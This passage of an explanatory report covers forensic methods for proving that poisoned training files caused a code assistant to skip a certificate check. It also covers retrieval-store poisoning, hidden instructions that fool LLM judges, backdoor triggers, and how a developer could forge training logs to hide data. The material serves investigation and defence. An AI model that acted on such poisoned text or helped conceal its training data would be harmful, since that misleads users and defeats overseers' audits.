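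MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as a training run for each output it analyzes. A vendor that already has a list of 20 suspect files can instead retrain once without them, using the original seed. MAGIC is more useful for comparing many possible groups of files. It may predict the effect of removing poison less well than the effect of removing random records, because it assumes that effects grow in proportion to the amount of data. A backdoor can instead appear only once the number of poisoned documents passes a threshold, as in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

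Repeating the original run without the 20 files would be an almost literal but-for test, but the result could still mislead. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that removing a record can have "noisy and idiosyncratic" effects on any single run. If the line also disappears when the vendor leaves out 20 harmless files instead, the experiment shows only that the line was sensitive to small changes.

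Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, account for this randomness by treating each training run as a draw from a range of possible models and asking how removing a record changes that range. Some records affect how widely the models vary without much affecting their average. Suppose every model trained without the 20 files skips the check 30% of the time, while with the files half the models never skip it and the other half skip it 60% of the time. The average is 30% either way, so comparing averages would show no effect from the files, even if the vendor's model was one of those that skip the check 60% of the time.

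The table shows how well these methods have predicted the results of real retraining. Most scores are rank correlations. A score of 1 means the method put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

| Method | Where researchers tested it | Agreement with real retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Older influence methods, tested by Ilyas and Engstrom | Image classifier; 2-billion-parameter language model | 0.25 at best; no better than chance |
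| Compressed influence method, *LoRIF* (2026) | GPT-2 | About 0.14 to 0.34, depending on storage |
| Rescaled influence functions, Rubinstein and Hopkins | Logistic regression | Close to the true effects; no single score |
| MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom | Image classifier; 2-billion-parameter language model | 0.96; 0.97 |
| Distributional attribution, Mlodozeniec and colleagues | Small networks | Predicted the changed range of outputs approximately |

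Ilyas and Engstrom's tests make the older methods look worse than they are, because those methods predict an average and the tests measured one particular run. Vary and colleagues show that seed noise shrinks the correlation between predictions and results by a factor of √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of seed noise to data effect and R is the number of seeds for each dataset. For their image classifier, even a perfect prediction of the average would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with single retrainings. They can correct for this with two seeds per dataset, but only by pooling the noise from many datasets, so the correction would not let an expert settle a dispute with two runs.

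No one has shown comparable accuracy on the largest models. *LoRIF* reports calculations on a 70-billion-parameter model after about 200 hours of preparation, but describes the usual comparison with retraining as intractable for frontier models.

### From failure rates to a probability of causation

Even if the vendor runs the full experiment and gets reliable values for p₁ and p₀, neither value is the probability that the files caused the line in the client's software.

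Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2018), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, explain why by distinguishing the effects of causes from the causes of effects. If Ann has a headache and wonders whether aspirin would help, she is asking about the effects of a cause, and a clinical trial can answer that. If she took aspirin, her headache went away, and she wonders whether the aspirin cured it, she is asking about the cause of an effect. The trial can't fully answer that, because nobody can observe what the same headache would have done without the aspirin.

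The two rates do set limits on the answer. Let q be the share of occasions on which the assistant would skip the check both with and without the files. The files caused the failure only on the remaining occasions when it fails with them, so the probability of causation is

PC = (p₁ − q) / p₁

The experiment does not reveal q, but q cannot be larger than p₀, and it cannot be smaller than p₁ + p₀ − 1. Putting those limits into the formula gives

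(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PC ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − p₀) / p₁

If p₀ is greater than p₁, the lower limit is zero.

| Failure rate with the files | Failure rate without them | Probability that the files caused the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 98% to 100% |
| 30% | 12% | 60% to 100% |
| 30% | 18% | 40% to 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 33% to 44% |

Failure rates of 90% and 2% give the claimant a very strong case on specific causation. The rates in Gao and colleagues' certificate experiments imply a lower limit of at least 93% for the seven attacks that used 20 poisoned files. But their removal test also took out clean files, and a claim against the contributor depends on the effect of leaving out only the planted files. That could have reduced the failure rate by less.

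If a model fails 90% of the time with the poisoned records and 60% of the time without them, the poison made failure more likely. But the probability that a particular failure would not have happened without those records is at most 44%, so the claimant would lose under the usual "more likely than not" standard.

The most difficult case is the one where the model fails 30% of the time with the files and 18% without them. If the files never prevent a failure, the probability of causation is exactly 40%. A defendant would favor this assumption, since there is no obvious reason for poison to make code safer. But retraining can change individual answers in both directions. If the outcomes with and without the files are independent, the probability is 1 − p₀, or 82%. The same experiment can therefore support either side, depending on an assumption that cannot be tested from the failure rates.

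An investigator has one advantage over Ann's doctor because a computer can repeat an event. If the vendor kept the random seeds for both the training and the reply, it could compare what the assistant writes with and without the files under the same random choices. A defendant could still argue that those choices are arbitrary, and a court would have to decide whether they belong in the comparison.

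### The doubling-of-risk rule

The lower limit explains why some courts infer specific causation from a doubled risk. It equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio p₁/p₀, so if RR is greater than 2, the probability of causation must be greater than 50%. When *Daubert* returned to the federal appeals court in 1995, the judges required evidence that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

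Dawid and colleagues discuss benfluorex, a French diabetes drug also known as Mediator. A study of more than a million patients found that people who took it were 3.1 times as likely to go to hospital with heart valve disease, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 4.0. If the figure reflects a causal effect and applies to a particular patient, the probability that the drug caused that patient's disease is at least 68%. Given the confidence interval, that minimum could be from 58% to 75%.

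The rule is unreliable in the other direction. Dawid and colleagues, citing the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, note that a risk ratio below 2 does not prove that the probability of causation is below 50%. In the case of 30% against 18%, the ratio is only 1.67, but the probability might be 82%. A court that required a doubling of risk would reject a claim that could well be right. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), several members of the UK Supreme Court also warned against relying on statistics of this kind alone.

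The doubling rule can produce odd results when poison adds to an existing risk. Suppose 1,000 clients use the assistant for the same task, and 300 receive insecure code when 180 would have received it anyway. The poison added 120 failures, but under the rule none of the 300 clients can recover from the contributor. If 120 clients would have received insecure code anyway, instead of 180, all 300 can recover.

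The result also depends on what the comparison leaves out. Dawid and colleagues describe this choice as partly a matter of policy, and give the example of tobacco companies that wanted credit for the health costs their customers avoided by dying young. Courts have usually rejected that comparison. Suppose the failure rate in the incident is 30% with all the files, 18% without the planted ones and 3% without any file that skips a certificate check. The lower limit on the probability of causation is then 40% against the contributor and 90% against a vendor that should have screened out all such files. The client could therefore have a much stronger case on causation against the vendor, provided it can prove that a reasonable vendor would have screened them out.

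### When there is more poison than necessary

Suppose three strangers each planted 20 files, and any one set is enough to produce a 90% failure rate. Removing one set leaves the rate at 90%, so the probability that this set caused the failure is between 0% and 11%. Removing all three lowers the rate to 2%, so the probability that the files together caused the failure is at least 98%. Each set fails the but-for test on its own, even though the three sets are jointly responsible.

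The law's exception for sufficient causes may prevent all three from escaping liability, but the claimant has to prove that each set would have been enough on its own to cause the failure. An expert could do that by training models on the clean data plus each combination of the three sets. There are eight combinations, so 20 seeds for each would require 160 runs, or about $2,800 at the earlier price. Ten sets would have 1,024 combinations, so the expert would have to test a selection.

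If one person controlled all three accounts, the right comparison would remove all 60 files at once, and the exception would be unnecessary. To prove causation, the claimant would then need evidence of who planted the files, because that determines which ones to remove.

Each set of poisoned files can also be too small to cause the failure alone. If the backdoor needs all 60 files, removing any set prevents the failure, so every contributor passes the but-for test, even someone whose 20 files would have been harmless alone.

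Redundancy causes particular trouble for influence functions, because they usually estimate the effect of a group by adding up the effects of its members. When records duplicate each other, removing any one of them changes little, so the total comes out too small. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of records:

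change in f ≈ (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇fᵀuᵢ + (1/2N²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀ H_f uⱼ

Here uᵢ is N times the estimated parameter shift from removing record i, and H_f is the curvature of the output in dispute. The second part is large when two records affect the output in similar ways. The correction tracked the effects of removing groups of records better than standard influence functions did on six combinations of data and model, but the models were small classifiers trained on ordinary data.

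Repetition also makes the responsible records harder to find. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tested this with invented facts. When the number of documents teaching each fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that one popular method recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%, and another's fell from 70% to 45%. Changing how the methods score individual tokens reversed much of the decline.

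A retraining experiment could wrongly rule out poisoning if the list of planted files is incomplete. If the vendor removes 40 of the 60 planted files and the remaining 20 keep the failure rate at 90%, the files will appear to have made no difference. A vendor that wants to rely on such a result should also have to show that its search would have found any remaining planted files.

### When a person also had to miss the fault

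The assistant's line did no harm until the programmer accepted it and the client shipped it. The poison can still be a but-for cause, because an event can have several. If programmers accept half of all insecure suggestions, the rates of 90% and 2% become 45% and 1%, and the lower limit is still 98%.

A better question for the defence is what the programmer would have done with a secure suggestion. Some programmers disable certificate checks themselves to get past an error message. Let a be the chance that the programmer accepts insecure code, and b the chance that the programmer disables the check when the assistant includes it. The chance that the flaw reaches the client's software is then

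a · p + b · (1 − p)

where p is the assistant's failure rate, with or without the files. With a at 50%, the results for rates of 90% and 2% are:

| Chance that the programmer disables the check anyway | Flaw ships with the files | Flaw ships without them | Lower limit on the probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 46% | 11% | 77% |
| 40% | 49% | 40% | 18% |

The lower limit falls below 50% once b exceeds about 23%. So even if the vendor showed that its assistant almost never skipped the check without the poisoned files, the contributor could still dispute that the files caused the customers' loss.

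Retraining can't measure the programmer's habits. The client's change history might show how often this programmer disabled checks before using the assistant, and the vendor's logs might show how often users accept insecure suggestions. An expert could also give programmers secure and insecure suggestions and record which ones they accept. The expert should use the actual line, because an attacker may have written the poison to look ordinary, and people may accept such code more often than an obvious mistake.

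## Can poisoned training be told apart from other causes?

Retraining without the suspect files is only worth doing if the fault came from training. The assistant could have written the same line for several other reasons, and most of them are easier to test. An investigator can repeat the original request with one part of the input changed, or with a different model, and see whether the fault goes away.

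### The rival explanations

A system prompt is a set of instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Agent memory is a store of notes that an AI system writes for itself and reads in later sessions. Suppose the vendor's assistant has both and also looks up documentation in a retrieval store.

| Rival cause | How it could have produced the line | What would separate it from poisoned training |
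|---|---|---|
| Malicious text in the input | A file the programmer had open contained a hidden instruction | The fault disappears without that text, and a clean model that reads the text also fails |
| Corrupted retrieval store | The assistant looked up a doctored help page | The fault disappears without the page, and a clean model that reads the page also fails |
| Corrupted agent memory | A saved note told the assistant to skip the check | The fault disappears when the memory is empty, and a clean model that reads the note also fails |
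| Changed system prompt | Someone at the vendor edited the standing instructions | The fault disappears under the approved prompt, and other users saw it start at the same time |
| Silent model update | The vendor replaced the model without telling anyone | The earlier version doesn't fail on the same request, and the update involved no new training data |
| Ordinary error | Any code model occasionally writes this line | Clean models fail about as often |
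| Misbehaviour learned without an attacker | Careless code among the other 79,980 files taught the habit | The fault survives retraining without the 20 files |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives investigators a similar list of causes and adds that the list should always include the possibility that nobody attacked the system, which is easy to forget once someone has alleged poisoning.

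Deleting text from the request can lead an investigator to blame that text for a fault caused by poisoned training. If the fault disappears when a retrieved page is removed, the page may have caused it alone, or the page may have contained the trigger for a backdoor in the model. To tell these apart, the investigator also has to give the original text to a clean model.

| Suspect model, original text | Suspect model, text removed | Clean model, original text | Most likely cause |
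|---|---|---|---|
| Often fails | Rarely fails | Often fails | The text itself |
| Often fails | Rarely fails | Rarely fails | Something in the suspect model that the text sets off |
| Often fails | Often fails | Rarely fails | A general habit of the suspect model |
| Often fails | Often fails | Often fails | An error common to models of this kind |

The clean model should come from the same base and be trained on similar code, because some models resist hidden instructions better than others. Otherwise, a malicious instruction that only the suspect model follows could be mistaken for a trigger. The wording of the text also helps distinguish the two, since an instruction to skip certificate checks explains the fault without a backdoor.

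### The tests in order

If the client kept a full log of the request and the vendor agrees to run the tests, the vendor first has to find the version of the assistant that wrote the line. Replaying the request on a later version shows only how a different model behaves. If the fault first appeared with an update, that isn't evidence against poisoning, because the 20 files may have been added in the training for that update.

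The vendor then replays the whole request many times with the original system prompt, retrieved pages, memory, files and settings, because a few replays can miss an intermittent fault. If the assistant skips the check 10% of the time, ten replays have a 35% chance of showing no fault, and it takes 29 to bring that chance below 5%. If the fault never recurs, it may have been a rare error, or the log may be missing something that contributed to it.

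Once the fault recurs, the vendor changes one thing at a time. With 200 replays of each version, the results might look like this:

| Test | Share of replays that skip the check |
|---|---|
| Full original request | 60% |
| Approved system prompt | 58% |
| No retrieved pages | 62% |
| Empty memory | 59% |
| All three changes together | 61% |
| One comment deleted from the programmer's file | 15% |
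| Full request, base model | 8% |
| Full request, clean model trained on similar code | 14% |

With this many replays, two rates near 60% can differ by about 10 points by chance, so the system prompt, retrieved pages and memory made no detectable difference. The vendor needs the test that makes all three changes at once in case a retrieved page and a saved note were each enough on its own to cause the fault.

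By the formula for the probability of causation, there is at least a 75% chance that this failure would not have happened without the comment. The clean model read the same comment and failed only 14% of the time, so it is not an instruction that any model would follow. The vendor's fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the assistant to react to the comment.

The failure could still have come from either the 20 files or a natural vulnerability caused by careless code elsewhere in the vendor's data. Replays of this model cannot show which, because both causes act through its parameters. To tell them apart, the vendor would have to retrain without the 20 files.

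If the fault had instead disappeared when a retrieved page was removed, and the clean model had also failed after reading that page, the 20 files would no longer be a suspected cause. Whoever wrote the page would replace the contributor as the suspected attacker.

The tests an investigator can run depend on what they can inspect. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm using the assistant finds that a suspicious entry in the retrieval store does not reproduce the fault by itself. The model's provider, which has the training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. An outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs, and cannot tell whether the cause lies in the model or in the data it retrieved. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate the provider's finding as high confidence, the firm's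 as medium and the regulator's as low.

The firm's test can miss an entry that does nothing alone but is a but-for cause when combined with something else in the request. The firm should also run the full request with only that entry removed.

### Tracing an answer to the text behind it

If the replays point to the retrieved pages, the investigator still has to find out which page was responsible. Removing pages one at a time fails when two of them say the same thing, and trying each page alone fails when the model needed both. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, deal with both problems by using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among people who worked together. It adds the texts to the prompt in many different orders and averages how much each one raises the probability of the output:

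contribution of text i = average over orders of [P(output | earlier texts and i) − P(output | earlier texts)]

Suppose there are two texts, and the output is certain when its cause is present and impossible otherwise. The three methods would give each text these scores:

| Situation | Removing the text | Using the text alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either text is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
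| The model needs both | 1 | 0 | ½ |

The first row has the same structure as the two fires that each would have burned down the house.

Calculating this for hundreds of texts would take too long, so TracLLM searches in stages. It divides the texts into groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups and splits each in half. It repeats this until it has K single texts. Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds all the responsible texts under certain conditions. One is that K is at least the number of responsible texts, which an investigator usually doesn't know.

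TracLLM was tested on questions for which a system had retrieved 50 texts, after an attacker had added five malicious ones to its database. It found 89% of the malicious texts on one dataset and about 80% on two others, taking 1.5 to 2.5 minutes per answer. Removing one text at a time found only 24% to 34%. But testing each text alone found 76% to 87% in about two seconds, so TracLLM's more elaborate search gained little here. In these attacks, each malicious text could usually produce the wrong answer by itself.

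The same group later built *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which measures how much attention the model gives each text while it writes the answer. On a dataset where TracLLM had precision and recall of 80%, AttnTrace reached 95% for both and took about 10 seconds instead of more than 100. If the original model is closed, the group suggests running the trace on an open one. A defendant could then object that the trace shows a different model's attention.

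RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe as the first tracing system for retrieval stores, relies on a language model's judgement:

1. Retrieve the five texts closest to the user's question.
2. Ask a language model whether each text tries to bring about the wrong answer, whether or not the text is true.
3. Remove the texts it flags and retrieve replacements, until there are five that it considers harmless.
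4. Ask the original question again. If the answer is still wrong in the same way, conclude that an attack on the store did not cause it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the first three steps on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three datasets, and RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts correctly. RAGForensics cannot trace attacks that aim to produce random errors instead of a particular answer, because the wrong answer then contains too little information about which text to look for.

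Five months later, the same team reported in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) that RAGForensics missed 79% of the poisoned texts on one dataset and 87% on another under an attack that makes the system refuse to answer. The poisoned texts contained instructions that misled the language model acting as judge.

Their new tool, RAGOrigin, depends less on such a judge. It scores each text on how close it is to the question, how relevant it is, and how likely the model is to give the wrong answer when given that text. It then splits the texts into two clusters and labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned. Across 15 attacks and seven datasets, it caught almost all of the poisoned texts, and in the main tests it wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless ones.

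RAGOrigin always labels one cluster as poison, so it would flag some texts even if none were poisoned. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest first asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the documents are probably not to blame. This check recognised 97% of ordinary errors. However, a model poisoned during training would also give its wrong answer without the documents, and the check would class that as an ordinary error. The check can distinguish errors caused by documents from errors caused by the model, but it can't identify why the model is wrong.

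### Why this is easier than tracing training data

RAGOrigin missed most of the poisoned files when Gao and colleagues tested it on training data. It does far better on retrieved documents, which is the easier task and the one it was designed for.

RAGOrigin usually narrows its search to a few dozen texts, so with a false-positive rate of 3% it wrongly flags about one text per trace. A method with the same rate would wrongly flag 2,400 of the vendor's 80,000 files. If the system kept a log, it also shows exactly what the model read. The investigator can then delete a document and repeat the query within seconds, while testing the effect of a training file requires retraining the model. A RAGOrigin trace costs less than a tenth of a cent.

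These tools also work without access to the model's parameters, so a company that rents its model can use them. But they need the text that the model read. That text is the easiest evidence to test, but according to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the full prompt is usually lost when the request ends unless the system saves it, while training data tends to last much longer.

Agent memory is a particular problem because investigators may not think to check it. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard attribution method attributed all 64 failures caused by corrupted memory to the model instead. Comparing outcomes with and without individual memory entries identified the responsible entry in 87.5% of cases, with no false alarms.

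A successful trace also doesn't prove an attack. Wang and colleagues used TracLLM on a well-known case in which Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, and traced the suggestion to a joke on Reddit. The joke caused the bad advice, but its writer didn't intend to corrupt a search engine.

### Did the Pravda network poison chatbots?

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots were repeating false stories from a network of pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda. It had tested ten chatbots on 15 of these stories. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%.

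NewsGuard described this as "grooming", or flooding the web with false claims so that they end up either in a model's training data or in the search results it uses. These are different causes, but later accounts did not distinguish them. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* said the content was "incorporated into the training data of major AI chatbots". NewsGuard's figures could not establish that, because several of the chatbots could search the web and a wrong answer does not show whether the claim came from training data or search results.

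Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, concluded instead that chatbots cited Pravda sites because of "data voids", topics on which a search finds little reliable information. They asked four chatbots 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each one to allow for chance, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 answered narrow questions about details that mainstream news had barely covered, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. No answers to broad questions, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, cited a Pravda site.

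They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. The two studies used different questions and partly different chatbots, so the gap between 33.5% and 5% does not show that either figure is wrong. The 416 answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they are repeated answers to only 13 questions.

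A chatbot that links to a page has probably just retrieved it, so the citations are good evidence about search but much weaker evidence about training. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, and it never cited Pravda. It might have learned the claims in training, found them on other websites, or made them up. Alyukov and colleagues thought it unlikely that the chatbots had invented the claims, partly because several of them supported the same ones, but they did not test this.

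A better test would put the same questions to the models with search switched off, and would include an older model whose training data ended before the stories appeared. If a newer model repeated a story and the older one didn't, training would be the likely source. Even then, the model might have learned the story from the original source rather than from Pravda, whose sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources.

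Data voids and deliberate manipulation can both be part of the explanation. A void helps explain how a false story reached a chatbot, but not why someone published it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation, notes earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting voids. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets voids, because its sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not mainstream outlets have covered the subject.

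DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) later found Pravda content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and reported further signs that models had absorbed it. This does not prove that any particular chatbot was trained on the content. Search remains the better explanation for the 2025 answers that cited Pravda. Neither of the 2025 studies can establish whether training contributed to the answers that did not cite it.

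### Why did Grok bring up South Africa?

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The computer scientist Jennifer Golbeck received one of these answers after she posted a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true. xAI soon announced that early that morning someone had changed the system prompt of the Grok account on X without authorisation, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

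The pattern of the remarks supports this account. They began suddenly, appeared regardless of the question, and stopped within hours. Poisoned training could have produced such an abrupt change only if xAI had released a new model and withdrawn it the same day. A backdoor in the existing model would have needed a trigger, and the posts had little in common beyond being addressed to Grok. Some users also got replies from Grok stating that its creators had instructed it to discuss the subject. This is weaker evidence, because a chatbot's explanations of its own behaviour can be false.

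Outsiders could not run the most direct test, which was to give the same model the same posts with the old and new prompts. xAI later published the system prompts Grok was then using and promised stricter review of changes, but it did not name the person responsible. There is good evidence that the prompt caused the remarks, but the public has only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised.

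## Can records show what a model was trained on and who supplied it?

In the incident, only the vendor can see which files it trained the assistant on, just as only xAI could see who had edited Grok's prompt. If the replays suggest that the failure came from fine-tuning, the claimant still has to prove exposure, meaning that the vendor trained this version of the assistant on the 20 files. The evidence can come from the model's behaviour or from the vendor's records.

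### Guessing from the model's outputs

Membership inference means predicting whether a particular record was in a model's training data, usually from the model's outputs. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes a very simple method. Training lowers a model's loss on the records it learns from, so a record with a low loss is more likely to have been in the training data. An investigator measures the model's loss on a record and concludes that the model trained on it if the loss is below some threshold.

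But a model can also have a low loss on a file it has never seen, because the file is repetitive or resembles thousands of others. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can rule this out for a large commercial model. An expert would need to know the false-positive rate:

FPR = P(T(f, x) ∈ S | f was trained without x)

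Here f is the model, x is the file, T is a measurement such as the loss, and S is the range of results that the expert treats as proof. To measure this rate, the expert would have to train many models without x. That is very expensive and requires the rest of the training data and the exact training procedure, which developers usually keep secret.

Researchers have tried to estimate the rate without retraining, most often by testing the model on text it cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training ended. Zhang and colleagues object that newer text differs from older text in other ways. A model from 2022 will assign a low probability to an article about a 2023 balloon flight whether or not it trained on the older articles in the comparison.

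They also give an example in which the estimate fails for a different reason. Suppose half of all models trained without the disputed file x happen to have a loss of 0 on it and the other half a loss of 1, while every other unseen file has a loss of 1. An expert who tests one model on a thousand other unseen files will find no false positives, but the real false-positive rate for x is 50%.

Another approach compares a published article with its unpublished drafts. This fails because other people quote published articles, so a model can learn the wording without training on the article itself. Code has the same problem. Programmers often copy each other's files, so the assistant might have learned the contents of a suspect file from someone else's copy.

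The vendor's own fine-tuning is a partial exception. At the prices used earlier, one run costs about $17, so the vendor could train many models without the 20 files and measure the false-positive rate directly. But a vendor willing to do this could simply search its dataset for the files. Membership inference would then be useful mainly for checking that the vendor had handed over the real dataset.

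### Planted markers and extracted text

A publisher can prepare for a dispute by adding a random nine-digit number to everything it puts online. There are a billion such numbers. If a model has never seen the one in a particular article, that number is no more likely than any other to have a low loss. An investigator can therefore rank the possible numbers by the model's loss and see where the real one comes. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of its landing in the top k by accident is at most

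FPR ≤ k / 1,000,000,000

A number the model had never seen would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking in the top 1,000, and establishing this requires no retraining. The proof holds only if the publisher chose the number at random and the model had no other way of learning it. The bound limits only the risk of a false accusation. A model may learn very little from a number it saw once, so a poor ranking is weak evidence that the developer didn't use the article.

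Watermarks follow the same principle. The owner alters the data in a secret, random way before publishing it and later tests whether a model has picked up the alteration.

Data extraction needs no preparation. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, it almost certainly trained on that passage, because the chance of writing it by accident is negligible. In the incident, the client could give the assistant the opening lines of a suspect file and see whether it reproduces the next hundred. This would work only if the file contains something more distinctive than a skipped certificate check.

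The trigger may act as a marker in the 20 files, even though nobody in the incident planted one to help an investigator. Suppose all 20 files contain the same meaningless comment and it appears nowhere else in public code. If the assistant reacts to that comment and not to thousands of similar meaningless ones, it very probably learned the comment from those files or from copies of them. However, the expert must find the comment by reading the files. If the expert instead searches the model for a comment that produces a reaction and then ranks it against others, it is certain to rank high because it was chosen for that reaction.

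### What the vendor's own records can show

A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and it is impractical to create a different file with the same hash. A developer can sign a model checkpoint with a secret key so anyone can later confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. A training log records the data used at each step, the settings and the random seeds. An AI bill of materials lists the datasets, base model and software that went into a system.

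| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset hashes | The files now in evidence match the ones the vendor recorded | Whether the vendor trained the model on them |
| Signed checkpoint | The model has not changed since the vendor signed it | What the vendor trained it on |
| Training log | Which files the vendor used, in what order and with what settings | Whether the vendor has altered the log |
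| AI bill of materials | Which datasets and base model the vendor listed | Which individual files, and whether the list is accurate |

The records are much more useful when they are combined. If the log identifies every file by its hash and ends with the hash of the finished model, an investigator can trace a suspect file to a particular version of the assistant. The vendor should record each file's hash both as it arrived and as it went into training, because developers often strip out comments or licence notices before training, and the hash then no longer matches that of the published file.

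The date of a record matters as much as its contents. After receiving a complaint, a vendor could delete the 20 files, calculate new hashes and present them as the originals. It could not do so if it had lodged a hash of the whole log with an outside party when training finished. The vendor would not have known then that the files would cause trouble, so it would have had no reason to leave them out.

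### Checking that the log is true

If the claimant distrusts the log, an expert can repeat the training and see whether it produces the same model. An exact match is unlikely even with an accurate log, because chips that work in parallel can add numbers in different orders, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow as training continues.

Proof of learning avoids this by checking short stretches of training. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes it, the developer keeps a log of checkpoints, recording with each one the data that led to it and other details, such as the state of the training software. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data listed for the next, and rejects the log if the result is too far from that next checkpoint. Checking every stretch means repeating the whole training run, so for a large model the verifier would check only a sample.

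A sample can miss a small amount of poison. If the log is false in m steps and the verifier repeats a random share c of all steps, the chance of missing every false one is about

(1 − c)^m

The vendor goes through its 80,000 files three times, so the 20 files come up 60 times, mostly in separate steps. A verifier who repeats 5% of the steps has about a 5% chance of missing every appearance, and one who repeats 1% has a 55% chance. But the verifier can repeat the entire run for $17. Pretraining is harder to check. If 250 poisoned documents each come up once and the verifier repeats one step in a thousand, the chance of missing them all is 78%. Each step may also cover thousands of documents, so replacing one might change the result by less than the verifier's allowance for rounding.

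*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a more direct goal called proof of training data, meaning any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of what data produced a model. One technique makes the developer commit to a random seed before training, which limits how freely it can choose a convenient data order afterwards. Another uses the tendency of models to temporarily fit data they have just seen unusually well. If the log lists a file just before a checkpoint and the checkpoint shows no sign of that effect, the entry is suspect. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every known attack on proof of learning.

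### Can a developer forge the log?

A model learns from each batch of records only through their average gradient. Two different batches with the same average gradient would therefore change the model in the same way. A developer that wants to hide a record could look for a substitute batch B′ that does not contain it and satisfies

‖g(B′) − g(B)‖ ≤ τ

where B is the real batch, g is the average gradient and τ is the difference that a verifier will tolerate. The developer then puts B′ in the log. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) raised this possibility for developers that must show they have retrained a model without certain data. Such a developer holds the complete log of the original run, so it could rewrite the log and keep the old model.

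Forging could undermine almost any training record. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) observes that forging seems to threaten the whole idea of determining what data a model was trained on. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers a model owner who wants to rebut a claim that a particular data point was in the training data, and a forged log would look like a very good rebuttal.

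More recent work suggests that forging is harder than it first appeared. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) calls it "statistically brittle" because suitable substitute batches are extremely rare in realistic data. It concludes that a forger would need unusual data that a verifier could easily spot. Forgery after the fact therefore seems difficult, provided the verifier has the log and sets a strict tolerance.

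To forge the log in the incident, the vendor would have to find substitutes for up to 60 batches. If it had already stored a hash of the log elsewhere, changing any of those batches would create a mismatch with that hash. If the assistant reacts to a comment that appears nowhere in its supposed training data, the vendor would also have to explain why.

### What developers do in practice

A vendor could use a zero-knowledge proof, rather than its own logs, to prove that it followed a stated training procedure without revealing the data, but producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself. Alternatively, some recent chips can sign a statement identifying the program they ran. If that program records a hash of its data, the claimant has to trust the chip's maker and the program, but not the vendor's later account. Neither method would show whether the data contained poison.

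*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) described research on verifiable training as "nascent". Developers could in theory have made claims about their data that outsiders could check, but they typically made general ones that couldn't be verified, especially about fine-tuning and the other stages after pretraining.

The simpler tools have since become easier to use, with standard formats for AI bills of materials and free programs for signing model files. It is unclear how many developers use them in 2026, and neither a signature nor a list of datasets would show whether a model was trained on 20 particular files. A claimant will probably find only ordinary working records, such as a folder of files, a training script and some logs, which the vendor kept for its own convenience and could have changed at any time. Commercial secrecy is another obstacle, since a full training log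 contains the model's parameters. Whether the law requires the vendor to keep or disclose any of these records is a separate question.

### When the data changes after someone lists it

Even perfect training records would identify only the files used. To find out who supplied them, an investigator has to trace the vendor's copy back to its source.

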